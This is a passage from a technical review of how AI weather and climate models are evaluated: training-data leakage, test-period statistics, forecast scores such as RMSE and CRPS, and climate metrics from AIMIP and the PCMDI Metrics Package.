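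Most quantities would not give such a clear result. If a model's temperatures become less accurate after 2014, it may have memorised the training years, or it may perform worse in a warmer climate. The timing of the wind cycle has little to do with global warming. The cycle also arises within the atmosphere, so a model should not be able to infer the wind direction from the prescribed ocean temperatures. And because cBottle does not step through time, it cannot carry a cycle forward from one month to the next.

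A correlation of 0.98 was therefore suspicious even before the test decade. A model that really simulated the cycle would gradually drift out of step with the observed one. There were about 15 cycles between 1980 and 2014, so a model whose cycle was one month too long would be about 15 months late by the end, and its winds would be blowing the wrong way.

Baxter and colleagues conclude that cBottle retrieves the state of the stratosphere in the training years from the pattern of sea surface temperature. The 36 training years contain only 432 monthly ocean maps, and a large network can associate each one with the winds that accompanied it. After 2014 the maps are new and the association fails. The real oscillation was also abnormal in 2016 and 2019–2020, which would have been hard for any model to reproduce, but cBottle's agreement with it ended as soon as the test period began, before the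 first of these abnormalities.

cBottle did not memorise everything. After removing the long-term trend, Baxter and colleagues found that its yearly land temperatures had a correlation of 0.78 with ERA5 in the training years and 0.87 in the test years. Ocean temperatures largely determine land temperatures, so cBottle could learn a relationship that still held after 2014. However, its average land temperature was 0.04 K too cold in the training years and 0.85 K too cold in the test years. Evaluators therefore need to compare training and test years separately for each quantity, because an overall score could hide a quantity the model had memorised.

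### How much a short test period can reveal

Keeping the test years separate also makes them few. Suppose yearly temperatures scatter around a straight trend with a standard deviation σ. If the scatter in each year is independent, the uncertainty in a trend fitted to *n* years is:

standard error of trend = σ / √(*n*(*n*² − 1)/12)

With a scatter of 0.1 K, the result for AIMIP's two periods is:

- 10 test years: 0.1 / 9.1 = 0.011 K per year, or 0.11 K per decade;
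- 36 training years: 0.1 / 62.3 = 0.0016 K per year, or 0.016 K per decade.

The longer period is 3.6 times the length of the shorter one, but its trend is nearly seven times as precise. The world has warmed by roughly 0.2 K per decade since 1979. Two standard errors over ten years come to 0.22 K per decade, so a model with the correct long-term trend could show no warming in the test decade, or about twice the long-term rate.

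The formula is only a guide. Warm and cool years tend to cluster, which makes the real uncertainty larger. In AIMIP, however, the models and the real atmosphere share the same ocean temperatures, so some of the scatter cancels when they are compared. Henn and colleagues did find that the models' trends were noisier in the test decade. They also had trouble measuring the response to El Niño in that decade, because ten years include only a few such events.

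A ten-year test period can show that a model has become too cold even when it is too short to measure how fast the model is warming. With the same scatter of 0.1 K, the standard error of a ten-year mean is 0.1/√10, or about 0.03 K. Land temperatures vary by more than 0.1 K from year to year, but cBottle's error of 0.85 K is still far too large to be chance.

### How physics-based models are tuned and how their projections fared

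Physics-based models also have a leakage problem, because the people who tune them know the climate record. Modellers who tune a parameterization, for example by changing how readily cloud droplets turn into rain, seldom hold back a block of years for testing. Even the developers of GFDL-CM4, who did not tune it to ERA5, had other observations of the same decades.

Some modellers have even tuned their models to match historical warming. In 2020 Thorsten Mauritsen and Erich Roeckner described how developers at the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Germany had lowered their model's climate sensitivity to about 3 K so that it would match the observed temperature record. A good match to that record was therefore no longer independent evidence for the model.

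Hand tuning gives a climate model less capacity to memorise data than training gives an AI model. Modellers may adjust a few dozen parameters, compared with the 450 million in ACE2, and no setting of a cloud parameter could store the winds of a particular month. But the best evidence that climate models don't match observed warming merely because they were tuned to it comes from projections that modellers published before the warming occurred.

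In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Zeke Hausfather, Henri Drake and colleagues compared 17 projections of global average temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with the temperatures observed afterwards. Ten were consistent with the observed warming. A projection can be wrong because of its emissions assumptions even when the model's physics is sound. The middle scenario in James Hansen's 1988 projection, for example, warmed about 50% too fast, largely because it assumed higher greenhouse gas emissions than occurred. Hausfather and colleagues therefore also compared the amount of warming per unit of forcing, and on this measure 14 of the 17 were consistent with observations.

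The earliest of these projections are especially strong evidence because they were made before most of the modern warming, so nobody could have tuned a model to it. They test only the global average, though, and a model can get that right while being wrong about rainfall in a particular region.

AI climate models are too new to have any such record. Developers could start one now by publishing projections and leaving the models unchanged. But with a yearly scatter of 0.1 K, it would take about 17 years to distinguish warming of 0.2 K per decade from 0.3 K per decade at two standard errors.

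### Forecasting events that have not happened yet

Waiting for new test data is practical for weather because the wait is short. It may also become necessary, because developers want to use the most recent data and will eventually train on any fixed test period. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues warn that this will happen to WP-MIP's test year. The strongest remedy is to publish forecasts before the event, since the outcome can't have influenced the network's training or its developers' choices.

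ECMWF has run such a test, the AI Weather Quest, since August 2025. Each week, teams submit forecasts of temperature, pressure and rainfall around the world for the third and fourth weeks ahead. They give probabilities for five categories, from unusually low to unusually high, that were equally common in the historical record. According to ECMWF's *Evaluation System*, a score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than climatology, which here means giving each category a 20% probability. ECMWF (2026) counted more than 45 teams in the first year.

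AI models look less skilful in these results than in many hindcasts. ECMWF found after the first two rounds that beating climatology three to four weeks ahead was still difficult. AI methods improved on physics-based models most clearly for rainfall. For temperature and pressure, only systems that corrected another model's forecasts added value. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* similarly reports that models built for ordinary weather forecasting often do worse than climatology after about ten days.

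One such system, MicroDuet, applies learned corrections to existing forecasts, including ECMWF's physics-based ones, and won the round from September to November 2025. *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (2026), by its developers, reports that it came first for every variable at both lead times. It beat 34 teams, three of ECMWF's AI models and the physics-based forecasts of six government agencies, which the organisers had already corrected for systematic errors.

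More models beat climatology as the year went on, but ECMWF's *AI WQ Advisory Board mtg 1 Summary of Results* (2026) attributes much of the increase to new entrants. Among models that took part in at least 80% of the weeks, the number with positive scores stayed fairly stable, so the increase may not mean that developers were learning from the competition. A real-time test prevents leakage, but evaluators still have to check whether a change in the results comes from better models or from a different set of models.

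The Quest also has some of the limits of a hindcast. According to ECMWF's *The AI Weather Quest*, it scores forecasts against a preliminary version of ERA5, so models trained on ERA5 may still have an advantage because their output resembles the reference data. With dozens of entrants, some will do well in any given week by luck, so results over a full 13-week round are more informative.

Hurricane forecasting is another real-time test, with higher stakes. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) announced that the company's model could give an extra day of warning. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the US National Hurricane Center (NHC), has been independently scoring the season's forecasts. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports his results up to 6 September for the Atlantic and the eastern and central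 Pacific. DeepMind's model predicted storm tracks better than any other publicly available model in the comparison, and beat the NHC's official track forecasts by as much as 30% at five days. It roughly matched the official forecasts of storm strength, but an older method that combines several models did better.

Part of the gap in track accuracy is deliberate. Lowry explains that NHC forecasters give up some accuracy to keep their forecasts steady, because officials can't plan an evacuation around a track that jumps every six hours. DeepMind's forecasts for Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September, were the most accurate but at first shifted erratically.

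One season is also a small sample, since forecasts of the same storm are not independent. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) counted only ten named storms in the Atlantic, one of which became a hurricane, although the Pacific was busier than usual. DeepMind's model had also beaten the official track forecasts at most lead times in 2025, which strengthens the evidence because that season was very different. It had three Atlantic hurricanes in the strongest category, according to *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026).

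Live forecasts should count for more than hindcasts. In 2025, ECMWF's AI model predicted hurricane tracks well but underestimated storm strength so badly that climatology would have been more accurate. In August 2026, ECMWF introduced a correction that cut the error in storm strength by a factor of three when its developers applied it to the 2025 season. Because they already knew how strong those storms had been, Lowry considers the improvement promising but wants to see whether it holds in future seasons.

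## Scoring weather forecasts

AI weather models can make hurricanes too weak, partly because developers train them on some standard scores that a model can improve by making its weather unrealistically smooth. WP-MIP's first results show that this smoothing is common in the AI models of national weather services. Newer models avoid most of it by training on a different score.

### Scores for a single forecast

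Suppose *f* is the forecast at one place and time, and *o* is the value in the reference data. The three most common scores are:

bias = mean of (*f* − *o*)

RMSE = √(mean of (*f* − *o*)²)

anomaly correlation = mean of (*f*′ × *o*′) / √(mean of *f*′² × mean of *o*′²)

Here *f*′ and *o*′ are departures from climatology, the long-term average for that place, date and time of day. *HEAL-ViT* (2024) gives the versions that WeatherBench 2 uses. These versions also weight each grid cell by its area, because the cells of a latitude-longitude grid shrink towards the poles.

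Bias shows whether a model is too warm or too cold on average, but errors in opposite directions cancel. A model that is 2 K too warm over half the globe and 2 K too cold over the other half has no bias, although its root-mean-square error (RMSE) is 2 K. RMSE gives extra weight to large errors, so one error of 4 K adds as much to the mean square as sixteen errors of 1 K. The anomaly correlation measures how well the pattern of forecast anomalies, or departures from the climatological average, matches the observed pattern. It is 1 when the patterns match perfectly and 0 when they are uncorrelated. It does not measure the overall size of the anomalies, so halving every forecast anomaly leaves it unchanged.

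### The double penalty

Imagine ten points in a row, with a storm at one of them. The truth is a peak of height 1 at that point and 0 at the other nine. Three forecasts have these mean squared errors:

| Forecast | Errors | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| A peak of 1, one point away from the real storm | 1 at two points | 0.20 |
| 0 everywhere | 1 at one point | 0.10 |
| 0.1 everywhere | 0.9 at one point, 0.1 at nine | 0.09 |

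The first forecast gets the worst score, even though it is the only one that contains a realistic storm. Meteorologists call this the double penalty, because the forecast loses points once for missing the storm where it happened and again for predicting one where it didn't.

Suppose a storm is equally likely to be at any one of ten points, with a value of 1 where it occurs and 0 elsewhere. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 0.1 at every point, because the average of the possible outcomes always minimises expected squared error. That forecast describes weather that never occurs. Better information makes the best forecast sharper, but it is still blurred. If the storm is equally likely to be at either of two neighbouring points, forecasting 0.5 at both gives a mean squared error of 0.05 across the ten points. Guessing one of the two gives an error of 0 half the time and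 0.2 the other half, or 0.1 on average.

A network that learns by reducing squared error therefore learns to blur whatever it can't place accurately. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, calculated how much blurring is best. Take a quantity that varies with a standard deviation of 1. If the forecast has a standard deviation *s* and a correlation *r* with the truth, then:

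expected squared error = *s*² + 1 − 2*sr*

The mean squared error is smallest when *s* = *r*. With a correlation of 0.6, a forecast that varies as much as the real weather has a mean squared error of 0.80. Shrinking its variations to 60% of their natural size reduces this to 0.64. RMSE falls by 11%, although the forecast contains no new information about where anything will happen. With a correlation of zero, removing the variations altogether lowers RMSE by 29%.

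Small features are affected most because they are harder to place. Meteorologists describe the size of a feature by its wavenumber, the number of waves of that size that would fit around the globe, so wavenumber 20 corresponds to about 2,000 kilometres. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) derives a penalty for slightly misplacing a wave that grows with the square of the wavenumber. The penalty for a 50-kilometre error is more than a thousand times as large for a feature about 200 kilometres long as for one of 8,000 kilometres.

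Subich and colleagues saw this while training a coarse version of GraphCast. The network quickly smoothed features about 400 kilometres long, then sharpened them only as it learned to predict them. At each stage, the features' strength closely matched their correlation with the truth, as the formula implies. When training moved from six-hour forecasts to three-day ones, the longer forecasts became smoother.

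The researchers then changed the training score. At each wavenumber, the squared error has two parts:

squared error = (*A*<sub>f</sub> − *A*<sub>o</sub>)² + 2*A*<sub>f</sub>*A*<sub>o</sub>(1 − *r*)

*A*<sub>f</sub> and *A*<sub>o</sub> are the strengths of the waves in the forecast and the reference. The first part measures whether the waves are strong enough, and the second whether they are in the right place. A network can reduce the second part by making *A*<sub>f</sub> smaller. Subich and colleagues replaced *A*<sub>f</sub>*A*<sub>o</sub> with the larger of *A*<sub>f</sub>² and *A*<sub>o</sub>², which removes the benefit of weakening the waves. After 26 GPU-days of further training on the new score, GraphCast's effective resolution, roughly the size of the smallest features it represents realistically, improved from 1,250 to 160 kilometres. GraphCast also predicted the strength of tropical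 cyclones and extreme surface winds better.

For NeuralGCM, Kochkov and colleagues used ECMWF's forecast errors to estimate how long features of each size remain predictable, and they excluded those features from the squared error beyond that time.

### What WP-MIP found

All six AI models in WP-MIP learned from squared error. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues first compared their temperatures at the 500 hPa pressure level, about 5.5 kilometres up, and then the energy of their winds at 250 hPa, near the height of the jet stream. The models differ mainly in how far ahead their developers trained them to predict:

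| AI model from | Training | Temperature error (RMSE) | Wind energy at day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF | Forecasts of several steps | Lower than ECMWF's physics-based model | Too low below about 2,000 km |
| Canadian, Japanese and US weather services | Forecasts of several steps, with GraphCast's design | Similar to ECMWF's physics-based model | Too low below about 2,000 km |
| China Meteorological Administration (CMA) | Fine-tuned on forecasts of up to ten days | Lowest of all after day 7 | Too low below about 8,000 km |
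| German weather service | Single steps of three hours | Grows faster than in the other AI models | Too low below about 2,000 km, but closest to reality |

Five of the six AI models match or beat ECMWF's physics-based model, the best of its kind in the comparison, on RMSE for at least part of the ten days. But McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues warn that this advantage may be superficial, because the developers trained the networks to reduce a quantity almost the same as RMSE.

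The wind spectra show how some of the advantage arises. A spectrum divides a map into waves of different lengths and gives the energy in each. To compare a forecast with the analysis, McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues calculate a spectral amplitude ratio for each wavenumber *k*:

γ(*k*) = √(mean of *E*<sub>f</sub>(*k*) / *E*<sub>a</sub>(*k*))

*E*<sub>f</sub> is the kinetic energy in the forecast, *E*<sub>a</sub> is the energy in ECMWF's analysis, and the mean is over all the forecasts. A ratio of 1 means that features of that size are as strong as in the analysis. A ratio of 0.6 means that their winds have about 60% of the right strength and 36% of the right energy. A ratio above 1 means that the forecast has too much activity at that scale, which may be noise. The ratio does not measure whether features are in the right place, so a weather map for the same date in another year would have a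 ratio close to 1 even though it would be useless as a forecast.

By day 10, all six AI models have a ratio well below 1 for features smaller than about 2,000 kilometres. The CMA model's losses are extreme, beginning at the scale of the largest waves in the atmosphere. Its developers fine-tuned it to reduce errors as far as ten days ahead, when few features are predictable, so the best way to reduce errors was to remove most features. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues liken its output to an ensemble mean, the average of many forecasts. Such an average is useful as a single best estimate of temperature ten days ahead, but it is a poor guide to how strong a storm could be. Its RMSE should be compared with that of a physics-based ensemble mean, not a single physics-based forecast.

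The German model has the opposite problem. The weather three hours ahead is highly predictable, so training did little to make the network blur its forecasts. The model's finer grid and training data probably also helped keep them sharp. But a ten-day forecast takes 80 three-hour steps, and the network was never trained to correct the errors that accumulate over several of them.

Like AI models, physics-based models can smooth their forecasts. The model from Brazil's CPTEC/INPE, for example, loses energy over a wide range of scales, which McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues attribute to excessive damping in its numerical calculations.

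Unlike NeuralGCM, the hybrids in WP-MIP start with a forecast from an AI model. A complete physics-based model then runs while a correction pulls its largest features towards that forecast. The Canadian hybrid corrects features larger than 2,500 kilometres, and the ECMWF and UK hybrids correct those larger than 2,000 kilometres. The physics-based model develops smaller features on its own.

This reduced the errors of the Canadian and UK hybrids to about the level of ECMWF's physics-based model, and the winds kept most of their small-scale energy. The hybrids also produce all the quantities that weather services need, whereas AI models predict only some of them. But the hybrids' temperature errors are 0.1 to 0.2 K larger than those of the AI models that guide them. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues think the double penalty on the hybrids' extra small-scale detail causes this. Hybrids can also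 inherit faults from the AI model, and the Canadian one gradually cools during the forecast as its AI model does. Hybrids also lose some energy near the scale where the correction stops.

RMSE can't show whether a hybrid's extra detail is worth having, because it penalises a realistic storm in slightly the wrong place more than no storm at all. To find out, an evaluator needs to score the probabilities that a set of forecasts gives.

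### Scoring an ensemble

Weather services estimate probabilities by running an ensemble of forecasts that differ slightly in their starting states or in random changes to the model. If 10 of 50 members have a gale in Dublin on Friday, the forecast probability is 20%. The usual score for an ensemble is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = mean of |*x*<sub>i</sub> − *y*| − ½ × mean of |*x*<sub>i</sub> − *x*<sub>j</sub>|

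The *x* values are the members' forecasts of one quantity at one place, and *y* is what happened. The first term is the members' average error, and the second is half the average difference between members over all pairs, including each member paired with itself. Lower scores are better. For a single forecast, the second term is zero and the CRPS is the size of the error.

In the ten-point example, a calibrated ensemble would have ten members, each with a sharp storm at a different point. Its CRPS is 0.9 − 0.09 = 0.81 where the storm is and 0.1 − 0.09 = 0.01 at each of the other nine points, which averages 0.09. Ten copies of the blurred forecast, with 0.1 everywhere, would average 0.18, which is twice as bad, even though that forecast had the lowest squared error.

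A model gets the best expected CRPS by giving the true probabilities, so training on this score gives it a reason to keep its members different. Evaluators also check directly whether they differ by the right amount. *Resolving sources of uncertainty in AI weather forecasting* (2025) uses the standard measure, for an ensemble of *M* members:

spread–skill ratio = √((*M* + 1)/*M*) × spread / RMSE of the ensemble mean

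The spread is the typical standard deviation of the members around their mean. In a good ensemble, the real weather behaves like one more member, so it should be about as far from the mean as the members are. The square root corrects for the uncertainty in the mean of a small ensemble. For example, if 50 members have a spread of 1.5 K and their mean has an error of 2 K, the ratio is 0.76 and the ensemble is overconfident. A ratio above 1 indicates too much spread. Bias increases the error, so it can make an ensemble with the right spread look overconfident.

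### Results of probabilistic AI models

*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's GenCast as the first AI model to clearly beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. GenCast is a diffusion model like cBottle, but unlike cBottle it steps through time, and each 12-hour step takes several passes through the network. Figures in *U-Cast* (2026) show that its advantage shrinks as forecasts get longer. For east-west wind near the surface, GenCast's CRPS is 18% lower than the ECMWF ensemble's after one day, 13% after three and 4% after ten.

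Other developers train on the CRPS itself. The network receives random numbers along with the current weather, makes two or more forecasts from the same starting point, and learns to reduce their joint CRPS. Each forecast step needs only one pass through the network, so these models are much faster than diffusion models.

ECMWF's version, AIFS-CRPS, was trained with only two ensemble members. At that size, the "fair" CRPS, which corrects for small ensembles, gives a perfect score if one member is exactly right, however wrong the other is. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) avoided this in *AIFS-CRPS* by using a mixture of 95% fair and 5% ordinary CRPS. The resulting model beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble by 5–20% for most quantities in the lower and middle atmosphere. Its members kept their small-scale detail for the whole forecast, while ECMWF's earlier AI model, trained on squared error,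 steadily lost it.

An early version of AIFS-CRPS had the opposite problem. Small-scale noise built up in its pressure patterns and spread to larger scales. The developers fixed this by changing how the network used its previous output. The model's forecasts remained worse than physics-based forecasts high in the atmosphere, where the training score gave errors little weight.

ECMWF put the model into operation on 1 July 2025 as AIFS ENS, with 51 members (ECMWF, 2025). *AIFS ENS becomes operational* (Lang and Magnusson, 2025) reports improvements of up to 25% over the physics-based ensemble. However, the AI model was worse for wind speed near the surface, and better for rainfall only in the first half of the 15-day forecast. It also had too much spread for several quantities. Its developers suspect the cause is the starting states, which ECMWF varies by an amount suited to the less accurate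 physics-based model.

Google DeepMind's FGN, released as WeatherNext 2, combines four networks and uses just 32 random numbers at each forecast step, which affect the whole globe together. Alet and colleagues used 2022 for validation and 2023 for testing. FGN had a lower CRPS than GenCast on 99.9% of targets, by 6.5% on average, and its spread–skill ratio was close to 1. Its cyclone track forecasts for three to five and a half days ahead were about as accurate as GenCast's with one day's less lead time.

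It is hard to say how much of this improvement came from the training score, because FGN is also much larger than GenCast and takes shorter time steps. But Alet and colleagues tested a smaller version with one network and no training on multi-step forecasts, and it still beat GenCast on almost every measure. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* cautions that skill also depends on other choices, including how the network represents the atmosphere internally and how much past weather it receives.

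ECMWF (2026) introduced version 2 of AIFS ENS on 12 May. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's latest model, which also learns from satellite images and weather stations. On forecasts for 2024, it improved on WeatherNext 2 by about 5% for conditions above the surface, equivalent to about six hours of extra warning. At stations left out of its training, its CRPS for temperature was up to 40% lower than that of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. From 1 July to 11 August 2026, after its training data ended, WeatherNext 3 beat version 2 of AIFS ENS by roughly 10% in the first week of each forecast. This comparison covered only six weeks, and each model was scored against a slightly different version of ECMWF's analysis.

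Models with this level of skill are also becoming cheaper to train and run. *Efficient probabilistic weather forecasting at quarter-degree resolution* (Choi and Hong, 2026) presents Astra, a model from Seoul National University that has skill comparable to GenCast's and cost about a tenth as much to train. Astra beats ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 98% of 570 combinations of quantity and lead time, and makes a 50-member, 15-day forecast in 34 minutes on one consumer graphics processor.

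Training on the CRPS also has a weakness, because developers normally calculate it separately at each point. Suppose that, in the ten-point example, one member has storms at all ten points and the other nine have none. At each point, one member in ten still has a storm, so the CRPS is again 0.09. But the real weather always has exactly one storm, and no member of this ensemble does. Someone planning for floods across the whole area would get badly wrong probabilities.

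FGN mostly avoids this problem, probably because so few random numbers control the whole map. Its CRPS for regional averages was 8.7% better than GenCast's. However, Rasp and colleagues report that individual WeatherNext 3 forecasts contain hexagonal patterns from the network's internal grid, most visibly in rainfall. Temperatures in its station forecasts can also jump every six hours, when the model draws new random numbers. The researchers explain that the model can score well in training without correctly representing how errors at different points are related. Probabilities at a single place are largely unaffected, so people who use only those may never notice the faults.

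### Checks beyond the headline score

When ECMWF updated its single-forecast AI model to version 2, the rising and sinking air in the tropics became much more realistic. Clare, Hahner and colleagues, in *Implementation of AIFS v2*, note that this did not lead directly to better scores. An evaluator who looked only at the scores would have missed both the original fault and its correction. A fuller evaluation could proceed in this order:

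1. **Measure bias and RMSE against several references.** At short lead times, AIFS ENS looked worse than the physics-based ensemble when Lang and Magnusson used ECMWF's analyses as the reference. The deficit disappeared when they used weather stations and balloons.

2. **Read RMSE together with the amplitude ratio.** If one model is smoother, the evaluator can blur the other by the best possible amount and compare them again. GraphCast's developers did this to show that its advantage over ECMWF's physics-based model did not come only from smoothing.

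3. **Compare spread with error for each quantity.** WeatherNext 3 predicts cyclone strength slightly more accurately than WeatherNext 2, but its ensemble is more overconfident about it.

4. **Check the spectra of the members and of their mean.** *Huge Ensembles Part I* (2024) recommends that members should keep the same energy throughout the forecast, while their mean should become smoother as they diverge. Spectra can also expose instability. Alet and colleagues used them to find that one of FGN's networks produced unstable forecasts, and replaced it before the final test.

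5. **Score regions and combinations of quantities.** Evaluators can calculate the CRPS for a region's average or maximum, or for wind speed when the model predicts its two components separately. The energy score, which *Super-Resolving Coarse-Resolution Weather Forecasts With Flow Matching* (2026) uses, extends the CRPS to many points and quantities at once. Maps and hour-by-hour plots of single members can reveal faults like the hexagons.

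6. **Examine the events that matter to users.** In April 2025, Storm Hans brought up to 446 millimetres of rain in a day to the southern Alps. Both of ECMWF's ensembles gave early signs of an extreme event but predicted too little rain, and AIFS ENS, with its coarser grid, was further off. Two weeks later it predicted a French heatwave better than the physics-based ensemble did.

7. **Repeat the tests when the starting data change.** ECMWF's 2026 update to its physics-based model also changed the analyses that its AI models start from. With the new analyses, version 1 of AIFS had errors up to 20% larger for temperature near the ground, although nobody had changed the network. Clare and colleagues had to fine-tune version 2 on the new data to fix this, and a small loss of accuracy remained in the Arctic.

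## Scoring simulated climates against the observed record

An evaluator can't score a climate simulation day by day, the way WP-MIP's organisers score forecasts. A few weeks after the start of a simulation, its storms no longer fall on the same dates as the real ones. Squared error would then be lower for a simulation with average weather every day than for one with perfectly realistic storms, just as it is lower for blurred forecasts than for sharp ones.

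Evaluators therefore compare statistics that do not depend on when each storm happened. For the historical period, AIMIP's organisers chose four: the average climate, its trend, its response to El Niño and the size of day-to-day variations. Forecast scores cannot replace these statistics. Ai2 ran eight five-year simulations with ACE2 after each pass through its training data, and *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* shows that the version with the lowest forecast error did not necessarily have the most accurate climate.

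### Average climate

Henn and colleagues averaged each model's output over the training or test years, which removes most of the weather, and then calculated the root mean square bias:

RMSB = √(mean over the globe of (model average − ERA5 average)²)

Most of the AI models had a lower RMSB than GFDL-CM4, the physics-based model in the comparison, both near the ground and higher up. Their temperature errors, like GFDL-CM4's, were largest over land and sea ice because the experiment prescribes the temperature of the open sea. Rainfall errors were largest near the equator, where some models were too wet in places where others were too dry. For most models, the five runs had nearly the same bias, so the errors come from the models rather than chance weather. Biases were usually larger in the test decade, when most of the models were too cold.

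### El Niño and day-to-day variations

To measure the response to El Niño, Henn and colleagues used the Niño 3.4 index, which tracks sea surface temperature in part of the tropical Pacific. For each place and quantity, they fitted a line:

monthly value = *a* + *b* × Niño 3.4 index

If a town is typically 0.5 K warmer when the index is 1 K higher, its *b* is 0.5. The AI models reproduced ERA5's map of *b* well for both temperature and rainfall, and most had slightly smaller errors than GFDL-CM4. MD-1.5, the model with one-month steps, was somewhat worse than the others.

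Part of this test is easy because the organisers supply the ocean temperatures, and air just above the sea stays close to the temperature of the water. The response over land and in rainfall is more informative because a model has to simulate how the warm water affects weather elsewhere.

Henn and colleagues measured day-to-day variation by calculating how far daily values in the 1979 output typically depart from the monthly average. Most AI models made these variations too small, typically by 2–10%. ArchesWeatherGen, which adds random variations to its output, came closest to ERA5. GFDL-CM4 made many quantities vary too much. Some of the shortfall over the ocean may be due to the experiment's setup, since sea temperatures interpolated between monthly values lack the daily fluctuations in ERA5.

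Rainfall was an exception. Of the four AI models with daily rainfall, all but DLESyM made it too variable across most wet regions. A shortfall of a few per cent in daily temperature variability may matter little for a seasonal average but matters more for extremes, and Landsberg and colleagues found that the AI models also produce milder monthly extremes than physics-based models.

### Warming over land

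The AI models differed most in their trends. NeuralGCM, DLESyM and the two ArchesWeather models reproduced most of the extra warmth of 2015–2024, although DLESyM had trained on some of those years. ACE2.1, MD-1.5 and cBottle did not. ACE2.1 and MD-1.5 also warmed too little in the training years.

Baxter and colleagues fitted linear trends over 1981–2014 to the AIMIP runs, their own 37-run sets from earlier versions of NeuralGCM and ACE2, and physics-based simulations. They counted a model as inconsistent with ERA5 if the ERA5 trend fell outside the middle 90% of the trends in its runs.

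Nearly all of this period lies within the models' training data, but the test is still hard. Land areas in ERA5 warmed by 0.96 K over the 34 years, which is about 0.00002 K per six-hour step. A network could fail to learn a trend that small and still predict the next six hours almost perfectly.

The table compares the results over land with those at the 250 hPa pressure level in the tropics, about 10 kilometres up:

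| Model | Warming over land | Warming high above the tropics |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based models with all forcings | 0.90 K on average | Almost twice as strong as in ERA5 |
| NeuralGCM, earlier version | Close to ERA5 | Close to ERA5 |
| NeuralGCM and NeuralGCM-HRD, for AIMIP | Close to ERA5 | Too strong, as in physics-based models |
| ACE2, original version with carbon dioxide | Close to ERA5 | Close to ERA5 |
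| ACE2.1 | Very weak | Weak |
| MD-1.5 | Slight cooling | Weak |
| cBottle | Close to ERA5 until 2014 | Close to ERA5 |
| ArchesWeather | Similar to physics-based models, but with sudden jumps | Too strong |
| ArchesWeatherGen | Similar to physics-based models, but with sudden jumps | Close to ERA5, but too strong lower down |
| DLESyM | Too weak | No output at this height |

How a model treats land may explain some of these differences. DLESyM receives interpolated sea temperatures over the continents and warms too little there, while NeuralGCM's physics-based solver carries heat from the ocean to the land.

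The ArchesWeather models show how a fitted trend can mislead. In each run, land temperature rises abruptly in some year between 1981 and 1994, starting with a change in the stratosphere. A straight line fitted through such a jump slopes upwards even if nothing else changes. A single jump of 0.5 K halfway through the period would look like 0.75 K of warming. When Baxter and colleagues allowed for the jumps, the ratio of land warming to ocean warming fell by 34% in ArchesWeather and 19% in ArchesWeatherGen. An evaluator who looked only at the fitted trend would have scored these models too highly because of the jumps.

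### Summer winds over Europe

Temperature trends are fairly smooth across the globe. Wind trends vary more from region to region, and one of them defeated every model that Baxter and colleagues tested. Between 1981 and 2014, summer winds about 10 kilometres above the North Atlantic and Europe changed in a wave-like pattern, with a shift towards southerly winds in some regions and northerly winds in others. The researchers drew a box around each of the pattern's four main centres in ERA5 and calculated:

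index = average over the four boxes of (model trend × sign of ERA5 trend)

The index is positive when a model's pattern matches ERA5's and negative when it is reversed. ERA5's index was 3.70 metres per second over the 34 years. The middle 90% of AIMIP runs ranged from −0.91 to 2.22, and the physics-based runs from −0.96 to 1.81. No model run reached ERA5's value.

A low index could mean only that the waves are in the wrong place, so Baxter and colleagues also calculated a quantity that depends only on their strength. It was again higher in ERA5 than in every run except one from the original ACE2, which means the models' waves are too weak.

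Other researchers have suggested that the cause in physics-based models is too weak a response to airborne particles from human activity. That explanation fits AI models less well because, although they do not receive particles as an input, their training data contain the real atmosphere's response to them. One possible cause in AI models is that developers train them to reduce global errors over hours or days, or a month in MD-1.5, so a slow change in one region has little effect on the training score.

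The AI models also underestimated a change in the winds above the tropical Pacific that scientists link closely to ocean temperature. They reproduced the pattern of the change, but ERA5's trend was outside the range of each AI model's runs. The physics-based models came closer to the strength of the change.

### The PCMDI Metrics Package

AIMIP's four tests cover a small part of what climate scientists routinely measure. The PCMDI Metrics Package (PMP), the free software behind PCMDI's AIMIP page, calculates hundreds of statistics for a simulation. Scientists have used it to track physics-based models from one phase of CMIP to the next.

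*A PMP-inspired Evaluation Framework for Assessing Deep-Learning Earth System Models* (Pallotta, Duan and colleagues, 2026) evaluates ACE2 and three versions of NeuralGCM. The original NeuralGCM does not produce rainfall. NeuralGCM-evap predicts rainfall minus evaporation, and NeuralGCM-precip predicts rainfall directly. Both were also trained on satellite measurements of rain. All four models received the same ocean data as the physics-based models from CMIP's sixth phase, CMIP6.

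For seasonal averages, PMP compares each model's error with that of the middle-ranking model:

normalised error = (model's RMSE − median RMSE) / median RMSE

A value of 0.4 means an error 40% larger than the median, and a negative value means a smaller error. ACE2 did well on most quantities. The original NeuralGCM was usually better than the median, while NeuralGCM-evap was consistently worse. ACE2 and the original NeuralGCM also reproduced the strength of large pressure patterns outside the tropics, such as the North Atlantic Oscillation, about as well as the CMIP6 models.

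Pallotta and colleagues scored rainfall against the Global Precipitation Climatology Project (GPCP), which combines satellite and rain-gauge measurements. ACE2's map of average rainfall had a correlation of 0.93 with GPCP's and an RMSE of 0.80 millimetres a day, although ACE2 produced too much rain along the main tropical rain belts. NeuralGCM-evap's map had a correlation of 0.63 and an RMSE of 2.60 millimetres a day.

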